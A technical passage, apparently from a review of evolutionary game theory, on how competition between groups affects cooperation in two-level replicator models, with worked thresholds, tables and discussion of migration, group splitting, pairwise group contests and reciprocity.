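The share of groups with a defector fraction below ε is still proportional to ε^θ. Selection within groups has made such groups rarer, but it has reduced the share with under 1 per cent defectors and the share with under 0.1 per cent by the same factor. Competition between groups doesn't change the exponent either, because all groups close to full cooperation have an average payoff of about R and copy themselves at about the same rate.

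Only the constant C changes. Cooney showed this for games in which he could solve the equation exactly, and Cooney and Mori (2022) state it in general in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*. Two populations that play the same game with the same λ can therefore end up permanently in different states because groups made up almost entirely of cooperators were rarer in one of them at the start.

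### Which groups multiply faster

The same calculation predicts whether cooperation survives. It is easiest if each group copies itself at the rate λG and no copy replaces another group. The proportions of the different groups are the same with or without replacement. Cooney and Mori note that the version without replacement also describes populations that expand, for example through cell division.

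In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of groups close to full cooperation changes for two reasons. They copy themselves at the rate λR, and they leave the class at the rate θ(T − R) as defectors spread in them. Together these give a growth rate of

λR − θ(T − R)

Groups close to full defection copy themselves at the rate λP. They don't leave their class, because selection within the group keeps them there. Over a long time, the class that grows faster determines the outcome. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, P = 1 and T − R = 2, so the rates are 3λ − 2θ and λ:

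| λ | θ | Growth rate near full cooperation | Growth rate near full defection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Defection takes over |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Cooperation survives |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Defection takes over |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | Cooperation survives |

When the exponent θ is higher, the share of groups with few defectors falls faster, because fewer groups with almost no defectors are available to replace those that leave this range. If no groups reproduce, the share of groups with under 1 per cent defectors shrinks by a factor of about 7 per unit of time at θ = 1, and by a factor of about 400 at θ = 3.

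In the long run, the number of mixed groups grows at the same rate as the number near full cooperation, because the mixed groups are ones that have declined from there. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a group takes about 3 units of time to go from 90 to 10 per cent cooperators. It can stay above 90 per cent for any length of time if it starts with few enough defectors. With one defector per million members at the start, it stays there for 5.8 units. Any group that is still mixed after a long time must therefore have started very close to full cooperation.

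For this reason, neither S nor the best possible group payoff appears in the comparison. In the game with T = 7 and S = 0, groups don't stay at the best mix of five sixths cooperators, and the comparison is still between 3λ − 4θ and λ, where 4θ is now the loss. In a Hawk-Dove game, declining groups stop at the interior equilibrium instead of at full defection, so λG(x_eq) replaces λ in the comparison. In the running example, it equals 2.33λ.

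The long-run average payoff of all groups is the faster rate divided by λ, because the total number of groups grows at λ times that average. In the table row with λ = 2 and θ = 1, it is 4/2 = 2, halfway between the payoffs of a group of defectors and a group of cooperators.

### What remains to prove

The comparison of growth rates assumes that one can treat the two ends separately and that the rest of the population follows. It also doesn't show that the population settles down instead of fluctuating forever. The first proofs depended on an explicit formula for the path of each group. The running Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a family for which Cooney had such a formula:

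x(t) = x₀ / √(x₀² + (1 − x₀²)e^(2t))

A group that starts with 90 per cent cooperators (x₀ = 0.9) has 60 per cent after one unit of time. Most games have no formula this simple.

Cooney and Mori removed this restriction by following groups backwards in time. They showed that, in the long run, the number of groups at any mix above zero is an exponential with growth rate λR − θ(T − R), multiplied by a bounded factor that depends only on the mix. This factor can't change which growth rate is larger. Their theorem covers every Prisoner's Dilemma. It also covers games with more than two players if the payoffs vary smoothly with x, defectors earn more at every mix, and all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups. If the starting distribution has a positive, finite exponent and constant, and the upper end grows faster, the distribution of groups converges to a fixed shape.

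Some starting distributions have no single exponent, because the share of nearly all-cooperator groups falls faster at some scales than at others. For these, Cooney and Mori use an upper and a lower exponent. Defection takes over if it wins the comparison at the lower exponent. If it loses, cooperators survive in a weaker sense: their overall share may fall but keeps returning above some positive level. If cooperators survive and the two exponents differ, the distribution never settles into a steady density. If the growth rates tie exactly, Cooney and Mori need additional conditions to prove that defection takes over.

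### What the equation assumes

The equation leaves out mutation and migration, so defectors never appear in a group made up entirely of cooperators. It also leaves out random drift within groups, so a group with a few defectors can never lose them by chance. Each of these processes could change the number of groups close to full cooperation, which in the equation changes only through selection. The equation also treats groups as copying exactly, whereas a real group that splits may produce two daughter groups with different mixes of cooperators and defectors.

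Drift disappears in the limits taken by Cooney and by Luo and Mattingly because selection stays equally strong as groups become larger. Luo and Mattingly also study a limit in which selection at both levels weakens as the population grows, so chance remains important at both levels. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) examines an intermediate case with drift inside groups but no random fluctuations between them.

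A finite population without mutation eventually has only one type, even where the equation predicts that both survive. Luo and Mattingly expect a large population to first spend a long time near the predicted mixed state, and they expect this time to grow without limit as the groups become larger and more numerous. They sketch an argument for this but don't prove it.

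## Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight when groups compete

In a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Hawk-Dove game, defectors spread in groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, and competition between groups has to offset that spread. In the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight, T is smaller than R, so defectors die out in such groups even without competition between groups.

The growth rates to compare are then λR near full cooperation and λP near full defection. Since R is greater than P, the cooperative groups grow faster for every λ above 0, and the tail exponent θ no longer matters. Cooney proves that the whole population approaches full cooperation at any positive λ, provided that some groups start with enough cooperators. Those groups need more than half cooperators in the running Stag Hunt (T = 2, S = 0), but any share above zero is enough in the Prisoner's Delight.

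### Following the share of groups above a cutoff

Cooney's proof tracks the share of groups in which the fraction of cooperators is above some cutoff higher than x_eq, say 80 per cent. Selection within groups can only move groups up across this cutoff, because cooperators earn more than defectors there. Competition between groups also raises the share, because groups above the cutoff have a higher average payoff than those below it. In the running Stag Hunt, the average payoff is G(x) = 1 + 2x², which is 2.28 at the cutoff and higher above it. The share therefore never falls, and since it can't exceed 100 per cent, it must level off at some value.

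Suppose the share of groups with at least 80 per cent cooperators levelled off at 95 per cent. At least 5 per cent of groups would then always be below that cutoff. Groups with more than 90 per cent cooperators have an average payoff of at least 2.62, which is at least 0.34 more than those lagging groups earn. Their share would therefore grow exponentially at a rate of at least λ × 0.05 × 0.34 and eventually pass 100 per cent, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every other level below 100 per cent, and it works for every cutoff close to full cooperation.

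In a Prisoner's Dilemma the argument fails at the start, because groups cross the cutoff downwards.

Cooney assumed that some groups start arbitrarily close to full cooperation, but remarked that it should be enough for some to start above x_eq, since selection within those groups will raise cooperation past any cutoff. Cooney and Mori proved this for the Stag Hunt by treating the groups above and below x_eq as two populations. In the running example, the long-run growth rate is λR = 3λ for the groups above x_eq and at most λG(x_eq) = 1.5λ for those below.

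Alexiou and Cooney obtained the same result for groups that fight in pairs. They also simulated the running Stag Hunt with 1 added to every payoff, starting with every mix of cooperators and defectors equally common. Without competition, half of the groups ended with only cooperators and half with only defectors. With λ = 1, groups at first moved towards all cooperators or all defectors, and then the cooperative groups took over. An all-cooperator group beat an all-defector group 98 per cent of the time in this simulation, but the theorem also covers contests where each side's chance of winning is close to 50 per cent.

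### The same start in three settings

The effect of group structure is easiest to see when every setting starts with the same overall share of cooperators, say 40 per cent. In the two settings with groups, every share of cooperators from 0 to 80 per cent is equally common among the groups at the start.

| Setting | Long-run outcome in the running Stag Hunt | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed population | Everyone defects | 1 |
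| Separate groups, λ = 0 | 37.5% of groups cooperate fully, the rest defect | 1.75 |
| Competing groups, any λ above 0 | Everyone cooperates | 3 |

Separating the population into groups helps even without competition, because the groups that start above one half no longer mix with the rest. Competition then spreads their state to the other groups. With λ = 0.1, the groups that started above one half make up 99 per cent of all groups after about 27 units of time. No group in this example starts above 80 per cent, so θ is infinite. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same population would therefore lose all its cooperators at any λ.

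Group competition also changes which features of the game matter. In a single population playing the Stag Hunt with T = 2.9 and S = 0, cooperation takes over only if more than 91 per cent of individuals cooperate at the start. When groups compete, only a few groups need to start above that level. Once each group has settled into all cooperation or all defection, only the difference between R and P determines which kind of group becomes more common.

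### How long it takes

The result for any λ above 0 applies in the limit of infinite time. Once every group is all cooperators or all defectors, the ratio of cooperative to defecting groups grows by a factor of e^(λ(R − P)) per unit of time, or e^(2λ) in the running game. The table gives the time until 99 per cent of groups cooperate.

| Cooperative groups at the start | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
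|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 2.3 | 23 | 2,300 |
| One in a thousand | 5.8 | 58 | 5,800 |
| One in a million | 9.2 | 92 | 9,200 |

Cooperation takes only a little longer to spread when very few groups start out cooperative, but much longer when λ is small. At w_I = 0.1, where a unit of time is about ten generations, even a population that starts with half of its groups cooperating needs about 23,000 generations if λ is 0.001. For humans, that is more than half a million years, during which the groups would have to stay separate and copy themselves accurately. In practice, a population with a λ this small looks the same as one without group competition.

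### The other two coordination games

All-cooperation and all-defection are also both stable in the Assurance game (R > P > T > S) and the Coordination game (R > P > S > T). They differ from the Stag Hunt in that T is below P, so even a defector loses when its partner cooperates. Mixed groups can therefore do worse than groups of defectors. Take R = 3 and P = 1 again, with 0.5 and 0 as the other two payoffs:

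| Game | T | S | x_eq | Average payoff at x_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 0.5 | 0 | 2/7 | 0.86 |
| Coordination | 0 | 0.5 | 1/7 | 0.86 |

Both games have G(x) = 1 − 1.5x + 3.5x², which is above 1 only when more than 3/7 of the group cooperates. A group that starts just above x_eq moves toward full cooperation, but it is at a disadvantage in competition between groups until it passes 3/7. In the Assurance game, a group that starts with 30 per cent cooperators takes about 3 units of time to reach 3/7.

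Cooney states the any-λ result for these games too, but his proof assumes that a group just above x_eq has a higher average payoff than every group below it, which is false here. The argument works with a cutoff above 3/7, because every group above the cutoff then has a higher average payoff than every group below it, and groups that start between x_eq and the cutoff eventually reach it. The theorem of Cooney and Mori doesn't cover these games, because it requires a higher average payoff at x_eq than in a group of defectors. The version for groups that fight in pairs covers them because it allows a cutoff above x_eq.

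The temporary disadvantage can delay cooperation but not prevent it. In a large population, the cooperative groups become rarer by a limited factor while their share of cooperators is below 3/7, and after that they always grow faster than the others.

### Prisoner's Delight

In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperators take over every group that has any, so a population in which every group starts with some cooperators reaches full cooperation even without competition between groups (λ = 0). Competition only speeds this up. Suppose 1 per cent of groups start with 50 per cent cooperators and all others with 1 per cent. In the running example (T = 2, S = 1.5), the overall share of cooperators reaches 90 per cent after about 10.7 time units at λ = 0 and about 4.5 at λ = 1.

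Groups with no cooperators are the exception. They stay as they are at λ = 0, but Cooney and Mori prove that they disappear at any positive λ as long as some other groups have cooperators.

Their theorem requires only that cooperators always earn more than defectors and that R is greater than P. The average payoff does not have to rise with every additional cooperator, so the theorem also applies to the earlier game with T = 2 and S = 6, in which a group's average payoff is highest when three quarters of its members cooperate. The population still ends at full cooperation in that game, however strong the competition between groups is.

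### Boyd and Richerson on groups in different stable states

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1990, in *Group selection among alternative evolutionarily stable strategies*, that competition between groups can select among several stable states. In their model, selection within groups is fast and keeps each group close to one of its stable states, while groups replace one another much more slowly. Alexiou and Cooney point out that the same conclusion follows from the two-level equation when both processes run at comparable speeds.

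This kind of group selection avoids the usual objection that defectors will undermine successful groups. But Boyd and Richerson's result depends on conditions that are built into the two-level equation. Migration must be weak compared with selection within groups, new groups must get most of their founders from a single existing group, and the better state must first become common somewhere.

Migration can destroy a cooperative group even though all-cooperation is stable. Suppose that defectors from elsewhere replace a fraction m of a group's members per unit of time. In the running Stag Hunt, the share of cooperators then changes according to

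dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1) − mx

At m = 0.05, a cooperative group settles at 94 per cent cooperators, and it collapses if that share falls below 56 per cent. As m rises, the two values move closer together until they meet at 75 per cent when m = 1/8. Above that rate, newcomers arrive faster than selection can remove them, and every group ends up with only defectors. Newcomers threaten cooperative groups most while those groups are rare, because once they are common, many newcomers are cooperators.

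How serious this is depends on whether cooperation is transmitted culturally or genetically. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evidence on human groups, argues that migration would erase genetic differences between groups but need not erase cultural ones, because newcomers can adopt local behaviour, and conformism or the punishment of rule-breakers gives them a reason to. In the equation, m can then be small even when many people move. For genetic traits, *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) challenges the view that modest migration is already a serious problem. That view came mostly from models of pairwise interactions and of benefits that rise in proportion to the number of contributors. With more complex interactions, conditional altruists can spread even when they start out rare, at realistic group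 sizes and migration rates.

The source of a new group's founders matters just as much. A group that copies a cooperative one starts cooperative, while a group whose founders come from a common pool starts with the pool's mix. Suppose groups contribute to the pool in proportion to their average payoff, so an all-cooperator group sends three times as many founders as an all-defector group. Cooperators then make up more than half of the pool only if more than a quarter of groups cooperate. If fewer than a quarter do, every new group starts below x_eq, where defection spreads.

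The haystack model is an extreme case, because all groups dissolve at once. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, describes Maynard Smith's version, in which timid mice cooperate and aggressive mice defect. If two timid founders leave three times as many descendants as two aggressive ones, the founders' game is the same as the Stag Hunt in the running example. The timid mice still die out if they start below half of the population. Bergstrom also describes Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel's result that, for founding groups of any size, all-altruist and all-selfish populations are both stable if each contributor's benefit to the group is greater than its cost and groups stay together long enough.

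The remaining condition is that a cooperative group must first exist. If every group starts below x_eq, each of them moves to all-defection, and there is no better group for competition to spread. Something outside the equation has to produce a cooperative group, such as chance in a small group or a few people who agree to change together. Even then, copies of other groups may replace it and any descendants it has had. Under the rule for group births described earlier, with w_G = 0.1, an all-cooperator group produces 1.3 copies for every 1.1 copies of an all-defector group. A single cooperative group among very many defecting ones then has about a 15 per cent chance of taking over.

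### Copying individuals from better-off groups

Boyd and Richerson later proposed a way for norms that benefit the group to spread without groups replacing one another. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), they extended the imitation model behind the replicator equation to a population divided into groups, and found that such norms can spread quickly under plausible conditions.

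Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is really group selection, since a trait presumably needs an individual advantage to spread within a new group. The Stag Hunt suggests that a difference between groups can start the spread and individual advantage can then complete it. In a group of defectors, a member who starts cooperating earns less than the others, but everyone in a neighbouring cooperative group earns 3 instead of 1. If seeing this makes defectors switch at a rate of more than 1/8 per unit of time, the group passes x_eq, and from then on cooperators also earn more than defectors within their own group. Unlike the replacement of whole groups, this process needs contact between groups, though too much contact would carry defection back into the cooperative group.

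### Turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

Reciprocity, punishment and social norms can lower T enough to make defection unprofitable among cooperators. Other arrangements raise S by protecting a cooperator who meets a defector. In the running example of the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, S = 0), raising S to 2 gives the Hawk-Dove example, and lowering T to 2 gives the Stag Hunt example.

In a single population with few cooperators, only the higher S helps. It lets cooperators spread to a third of the population, while in the Stag Hunt they still die out. Once groups compete, the lower T has the larger effect, provided that some groups start with more than half cooperators. The comparison of growth rates gives these long-run average payoffs when every mix is equally common at the start (θ = 1):

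| λ | Prisoner's Dilemma | S raised to 2 (Hawk-Dove) | T lowered to 2 (Stag Hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3 |

Raising S doesn't help groups close to full cooperation, where defectors still earn 2 more than cooperators. It also makes the least cooperative groups better off, so competition must be three times as strong to lift cooperation above the within-group level (λ > 3 instead of λ > 1). Lowering T stops the decline of cooperative groups.

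Smaller reductions in T also help. With S = 0 and θ = 1, cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma if λ exceeds (T − 3)/2, which is 1 at T = 5, 0.25 at T = 3.5 and 0.05 at T = 3.1. Below T = 3, any positive λ is enough. Cooney and Mori note that when the incentive to defect is weaker, weaker group competition is enough to sustain cooperation, but the average payoff still cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group. Alexiou and Cooney expect group competition to work especially well with reciprocity and punishment for this reason. They cite recent experiments and simulations in which reciprocity and group selection together supported cooperation when neither could alone.

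Punishment can also stabilise behaviour that benefits nobody. If people punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers, almost any rule is stable once it is common. Researchers then turned to competition between groups to explain why, of the many rules that could be stable, cooperative ones are common. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that this step was premature. It questions the assumption that real people punish cooperators who fail to punish, and notes that an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson sustained substantial cooperation without such punishment. If punishing free riders benefits the punishers themselves, groups can become cooperative without competing with each other.

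## Small groups, migration and other rules of group competition

The two-level replicator equation describes infinitely many groups of unlimited size that copy themselves exactly, never exchange members and succeed according to their average payoff. Under these assumptions, cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma if λR − θ(T − R) exceeds λP, which means that λ must be above the threshold λ* = θ(T − R)/(R − P). In the running example, λ* is θ. In the running Hawk-Dove game, 3λ − 2θ must exceed 2.33λ, so cooperation rises above its within-group level if λ exceeds 3θ.

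Above the threshold, the long-run average payoff is R − θ(T − R)/λ. It rises towards R as competition gets stronger but never exceeds it, even in games where mixed groups earn more than R. The name for this limit is the shadow of lower-level selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7 and S = 0, groups with five-sixths cooperators earn 3.08, but under very strong competition most groups have close to two thirds cooperators and earn about 3. Some of these results depend more on these assumptions than others do.

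### Small groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's 2006 model has m groups with at most n members each. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, 1 − ω + ω × payoff, where ω is the intensity of selection. The offspring joins its parent's group. If the group then exceeds n members, it splits in two with a small probability and otherwise loses a random member. When a group splits, another group, chosen at random, dies out. The model has no separate rule for group success, so cooperative groups split more often only because their members reproduce faster, which brings the groups to the size limit more often.

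Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, calculate the fixation probability of a single cooperator, which is the probability that its descendants take over a population of defectors. Groups usually become uniform before they split, so the cooperators have to win twice. Their probability of taking over their own group is approximately

1/n + (ω/6)(R − T + 2(S − P))

and the probability that the resulting all-cooperator group then takes over the population is approximately

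1/m + (ω/2)(R − P)

Without selection, the two probabilities would be 1/n and 1/m. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, S = 0), the first bracket is −4 and the second is 2. A cooperator's chance is the product of the two probabilities, which is 1 + ω(m − 2n/3) times what it would be without selection. With ω = 0.001, its chance is about 9 per cent higher in 100 groups of 10 and about 6 per cent lower in 10 groups of 100.

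Small groups help cooperation because chance can produce all-cooperator groups. In the two-level equation, a Prisoner's Dilemma group that starts with few cooperators always loses them, but in a group of ten, a lone cooperator's descendants take over about one time in ten if selection is weak.

Taylor and Nowak combine the two steps into one payoff matrix. Writing r for m/(m + n), it becomes

| | Against C | Against D |
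|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | (1 − r)S + rR |
| Defect | (1 − r)T + rP | P |

These are the payoffs of a single population with assortment r. The earlier results for trait groups therefore carry over, with the number and size of the groups determining r. In an additive game, cooperation needs r > c/b, which is the same as Traulsen and Nowak's condition, b/c > 1 + n/m. The running Prisoner's Dilemma isn't additive, so it changes in several steps as the number of groups increases:

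| m/n | r | Number of groups of 60 | What changes above this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 30 | Defection dominance becomes coexistence |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 40 | A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by chance |
| 3/4 | 0.43 | 45 | A lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators |
| 5/6 | 0.45 | 50 | A lone defector is less likely to take over than it would be by chance |
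| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | Coexistence becomes cooperation dominance |

With 40 to 50 groups, selection helps either type take over from a single individual. A finite population without mutation still ends up with only one type, so coexistence here means only that the rarer type has the advantage.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3.5 and S = −2 goes through bistability instead, when m/n is between 1/4 and 3/2. As with assortment, the sign of R + P − S − T determines which of the two routes a game takes. Taylor and Nowak reverse the two cases in their conclusion but have them right in their introduction and diagram.

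The conditions contain neither λ nor θ, and the splitting probability doesn't matter as long as it is small. But the conditions hold only when selection is weak and there are many large groups. If ω is large, defectors almost always win inside the group, and all-cooperator groups rarely form.

For the running Hawk-Dove game (T = 5, S = 2), the same matrix gives a stable share of 56 per cent cooperators with 20 groups of 60, and cooperation dominates with more than 60 such groups. The assumption that groups are uniform when they split is harder to satisfy in this game, because selection keeps returning a group to one third cooperators. Groups become uniform quickly only if selection is weak enough for chance to override it.

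Taylor and Nowak reject the view that group selection is kin selection under another name, which the match with assortment may seem to support. In their view, every mechanism for cooperation has to produce assortment, and they reserve the term "kin selection" for games between genetic relatives. Groups of unrelated people who imitate one another can also compete. They add that a 2007 inclusive-fitness derivation of Traulsen and Nowak's results by Laurent Lehmann and colleagues covers only additive games.

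### Groups with many types

Microbes in an animal's gut may belong to hundreds of types, and one type can cooperate with some of the others and exploit the rest. To study such cases, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) simulated groups that split, with 1,000 possible types, in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*. They drew every payoff at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most of their populations held up to 120 individuals in one to six groups. One step in ten brought an immigrant from an outside pool in which all types were equally common.

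With random payoffs, a quarter of all pairs of types are bistable and a quarter coexist. Among pairs that shared a group, bistability was more common and coexistence rarer when the population consisted of several groups. Adding groups of the same size strengthened this effect, but it levelled off after a few groups.

This is because a type's payoff against itself determines how well a uniform group of that type does. Types with high payoffs against themselves therefore became the most common, and two such types are usually bistable. If two types each earn 1 against themselves and their payoffs against each other are random, they are bistable with a probability of 71 per cent and coexist with a probability of only 3 per cent. Group structure here changes which pairs remain in the population, but not the class of any pair.

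A population divided into groups can keep more types even though fewer pairs coexist within a group. In De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen's simulations, when groups rarely split, different types took over different groups, and the population had more types than a single group of 120. When groups split every time they outgrew their limit, the same few types spread everywhere and diversity fell below that of a single group. All the simulations used the same payoff matrix and small populations, so the size of these effects may differ with other payoffs or in larger populations.

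### Migration and mutation

Adding migration to the two-level equation eliminates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however large λ is. Suppose that migrants from the whole population replace a small fraction of each group's members per unit of time. In the most cooperative group, selection within the group reduces the share of cooperators, and so does migration, because the average migrant comes from a less cooperative group. Copying groups can't produce one more cooperative than the most cooperative existing group, so the highest share of cooperators in any group falls to zero.

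Without migration, this argument fails because some groups start so close to full cooperation that they take arbitrarily long to decline. Migration prevents this by immediately bringing defectors into even the groups that had none. In the Hawk-Dove game, the same argument shows that every group ends up at the interior equilibrium.

Mutation has a similar effect. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, every group settles at the same small share of cooperators as a single population with mutation does. The strength of group competition affects only how the population reaches that share.

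These results depend on groups being unlimited in size, so that even a small migration rate brings in a constant stream of defectors. In small groups, migrants arrive one at a time. If migrants replace each member at a rate of 0.001, a group of 100 receives one every 10 units of time on average, and a group of 20 receives one every 50. Between arrivals, an all-cooperator group remains all cooperators and can copy itself.

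Comparing how fast all-cooperator groups multiply with how fast migrants arrive gives a rough condition for cooperation to spread. While all-cooperator groups are rare, their share grows at a rate of λ(R − P), which is 2λ in the running example. In groups of 100, migrants arrive at a rate of 0.1, so λ > 0.05 would be enough even if every migrant were a defector whose descendants took over the group at once. This is far below the usual threshold of λ = 1, which applies when θ = 1. A population that already has some all-cooperator groups has θ = 0, and without migration it would have no threshold.

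Migration does less harm to cooperation in the other two classes. In the Stag Hunt, cooperative groups withstand a moderate inflow of defectors, and in the Prisoner's Delight, defectors die out wherever they arrive.

### Groups that compete with their neighbours

Groups usually compete with those nearby, and this can help or harm cooperation. Ispolatov and colleagues placed 1,000 groups of about 100 members on a ring. Each individual has a cooperation level x between 0 and 1 and earns 2.5y − x when it meets someone with level y. An individual always earns more by cooperating less, so cooperation declines within each group. Each group plays the same game against its two neighbours, and it also earns more by cooperating less.

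About once per unit of time for each group, a group splits at random, and one of the halves replaces a neighbour. The outcome depends on how the groups involved are chosen:

| Group chosen from the whole population | Neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A group splits, more often if it has a high payoff | A random neighbour disappears | Cooperation disappears |
| A group splits, at random or more often if it has a high payoff | The neighbour with the lowest payoff disappears | Cooperation can persist |
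| A group disappears, more often if it has a low payoff | Half of a random neighbour replaces it | Cooperation disappears |
| A group disappears, at random or more often if it has a low payoff | Half of the neighbour with the highest payoff replaces it | Cooperation can persist, at a somewhat lower level |

When offspring groups replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared under the first rule even without selection within groups. The most successful groups have cooperative neighbours, so their offspring mostly replace other cooperative groups. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, and it also explains why the benefit of cooperation dropped out of the condition in the island model. In the alternative version, the offspring of a successful group replace the neighbour with the lowest payoff.

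Cooperation in these simulations therefore requires selection among neighbours but not selection across the whole population, which sometimes reduces it. When a group disappeared first, cooperation was highest if that group was chosen completely at random. When a group split first, moderately favouring groups with high payoffs increased cooperation only if selection within groups was relatively strong and splitting produced little variation. Otherwise, choosing the group at random led to the most cooperation.

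Unlike exact copying, splitting also produces two halves with different mixes of members, and some halves are more cooperative than the original group. Cooperation was higher when Ispolatov and colleagues made the split more uneven than if each member had chosen a half by flipping a coin. Members leaving in clusters would have the same effect.

The results were similar on a 50 × 50 grid. With the benefit raised to 4.5, average cooperation settled at 0.59, and at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

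Group events are frequent in this model. On the ring, a group takes part in at least one group event per unit of time on average, while selection within a group whose members are spread evenly between 0 and 1 lowers the average level by only about 0.01 to 0.08 in that time. Selection within groups would have much longer to act if groups lasted for many generations.

### Contests between pairs of groups

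In Alexiou and Cooney's model, groups fight in pairs and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. A group with a fraction x of cooperators beats a group with a fraction y with probability ρ(x, y). Here λ measures only how often groups fight relative to selection within groups, and ρ describes how much the mix of members affects the result.

They consider several forms of ρ. In a rule that Robert Boyd and colleagues used, a group's advantage is proportional to its lead in the share of cooperators. In another rule, it is proportional to its lead in average payoff. Under both rules, the model reduces to the two-level equation, with the share of cooperators or the rescaled payoff in place of G, so the existing theorems apply. A third rule is

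ρ(x, y) = ½(1 + tanh(s(G(x) − G(y))))

where s is the sensitivity to payoff. This function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and the benefit of a higher payoff now depends on the opponent, so the older proofs no longer work.

The comparison of growth rates still suggests what the threshold should be. Among all-defector groups, an all-cooperator group wins a fraction ρ(1, 0) of its fights and loses a fraction ρ(0, 1). Groups close to full cooperation therefore multiply at a rate of λ(ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1)), and they leave that range at a rate of θ(T − R) as defectors spread in them. This gives

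λ* = θ(T − R) / (ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1))

In a Hawk-Dove game, x_eq replaces 0. For the running examples, the S-shaped rule gives the following thresholds:

| Sensitivity s | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1θ | 30.0θ |
| 1 | 2.1θ | 3.4θ |
| 10 | 2.0θ | 2.0θ |

When payoff has little influence on fights, the Hawk-Dove threshold is three times the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold, as in the two-level equation. This is because all-cooperator groups earn only 0.67 more than groups at the interior equilibrium in Hawk-Dove, but 2 more than all-defector groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the group with the higher payoff almost always wins, the size of its lead no longer matters and the two thresholds are the same. Neither threshold can fall below θ(T − R), because a group can't do better than win every fight.

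Alexiou and Cooney proved part of this. They showed that the tail exponent stays constant over time, as in the two-level equation, and that defection takes over in the Prisoner's Dilemma if λ is below θ(T − R) divided by the largest possible difference between ρ(x, y) and ρ(y, x). In the running example, the largest difference is between all cooperators and all defectors, so the proof covers every λ below the conjectured threshold. In the game with T = 7 and S = 0, the strongest opponent for a group of defectors is a group with five-sixths cooperators. For s = 1, the proof therefore covers only λ below 4.13θ, while the conjectured threshold is 4.15θ.

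They showed that a steady mix of groups must satisfy certain conditions if it exists, and their simulations agreed with the resulting formulas for both games. They haven't proved that cooperation survives above the threshold, but the Stag Hunt result is a theorem.

The shadow of lower-level selection also has a counterpart here. In a steady state, the average group's probability of beating an all-cooperator group is

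½ − θ(T − R)/(2λ)

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma with θ = 1, this is 25 per cent at λ = 4 and 45 per cent at λ = 20, and it never exceeds 50 per cent. In the game with T = 7, a group with five-sixths cooperators beats an all-cooperator group 54 per cent of the time if s = 1, but the population doesn't reach this better result even with unlimited competition.

This limit applies to success in fights, which isn't always the same as payoff. Under Boyd and colleagues' rule, the group with more cooperators has the advantage, even if its average payoff is lower. Solving the equation for T = 7, S = 0, λ = 24 and θ = 1 gives an average of 83 per cent cooperators and an average payoff of 3.03, which is more than the 3 of an all-cooperator group. Competition between groups favours full cooperation, but selection within groups reduces cooperation, so the population settles close to the mix with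 the highest payoff. Much stronger competition would lower the payoff towards 3.

### Assortment and reciprocity inside competing groups

Lasting groups may also have an internal structure that favours cooperators. If members of a group meet their own type with an extra probability r, assortment lowers the advantage of a rare defector among cooperators from T − R to T − R − r(T − P). It doesn't change the payoffs of uniform groups. Cooney therefore obtains the threshold

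λ* = θ(T − R − r(T − P)) / (R − P)

as long as defection still dominates within groups. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this is θ(1 − 2r).

Cooney compares assortment with indirect reciprocity, in which people base their behaviour on others' reputations. A cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and then defects too. This changes S to (1 − q)S + qP and T to (1 − q)T + qP. If q = r, T falls by the same amount as with assortment, so the threshold formula is the same. But S rises towards P and never above it, so a few cooperators among defectors are always at a disadvantage. When q exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 in the running example, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

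Direct reciprocity, in which the same two people meet repeatedly, has the same effect. Taylor and Nowak consider cooperators who play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The payoffs per round are the same as with indirect reciprocity, except that w, the probability of another round, replaces q. The class changes at w = 1/2, which corresponds to an average of two rounds.

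| r or q | Class with assortment | λ* with assortment | Class with reciprocity | λ* with reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defection dominance | θ | Defection dominance | θ |
| 0.2 | Defection dominance | 0.6θ | Defection dominance | 0.6θ |
| 0.4 | Coexistence at 33% | 0.33θ | Defection dominance | 0.2θ |
| 0.45 | Coexistence at 64% | 0.33θ | Defection dominance | 0.1θ |
| 0.6 | Cooperation dominance | None needed | Bistability, threshold 50% | Any λ above 0 |

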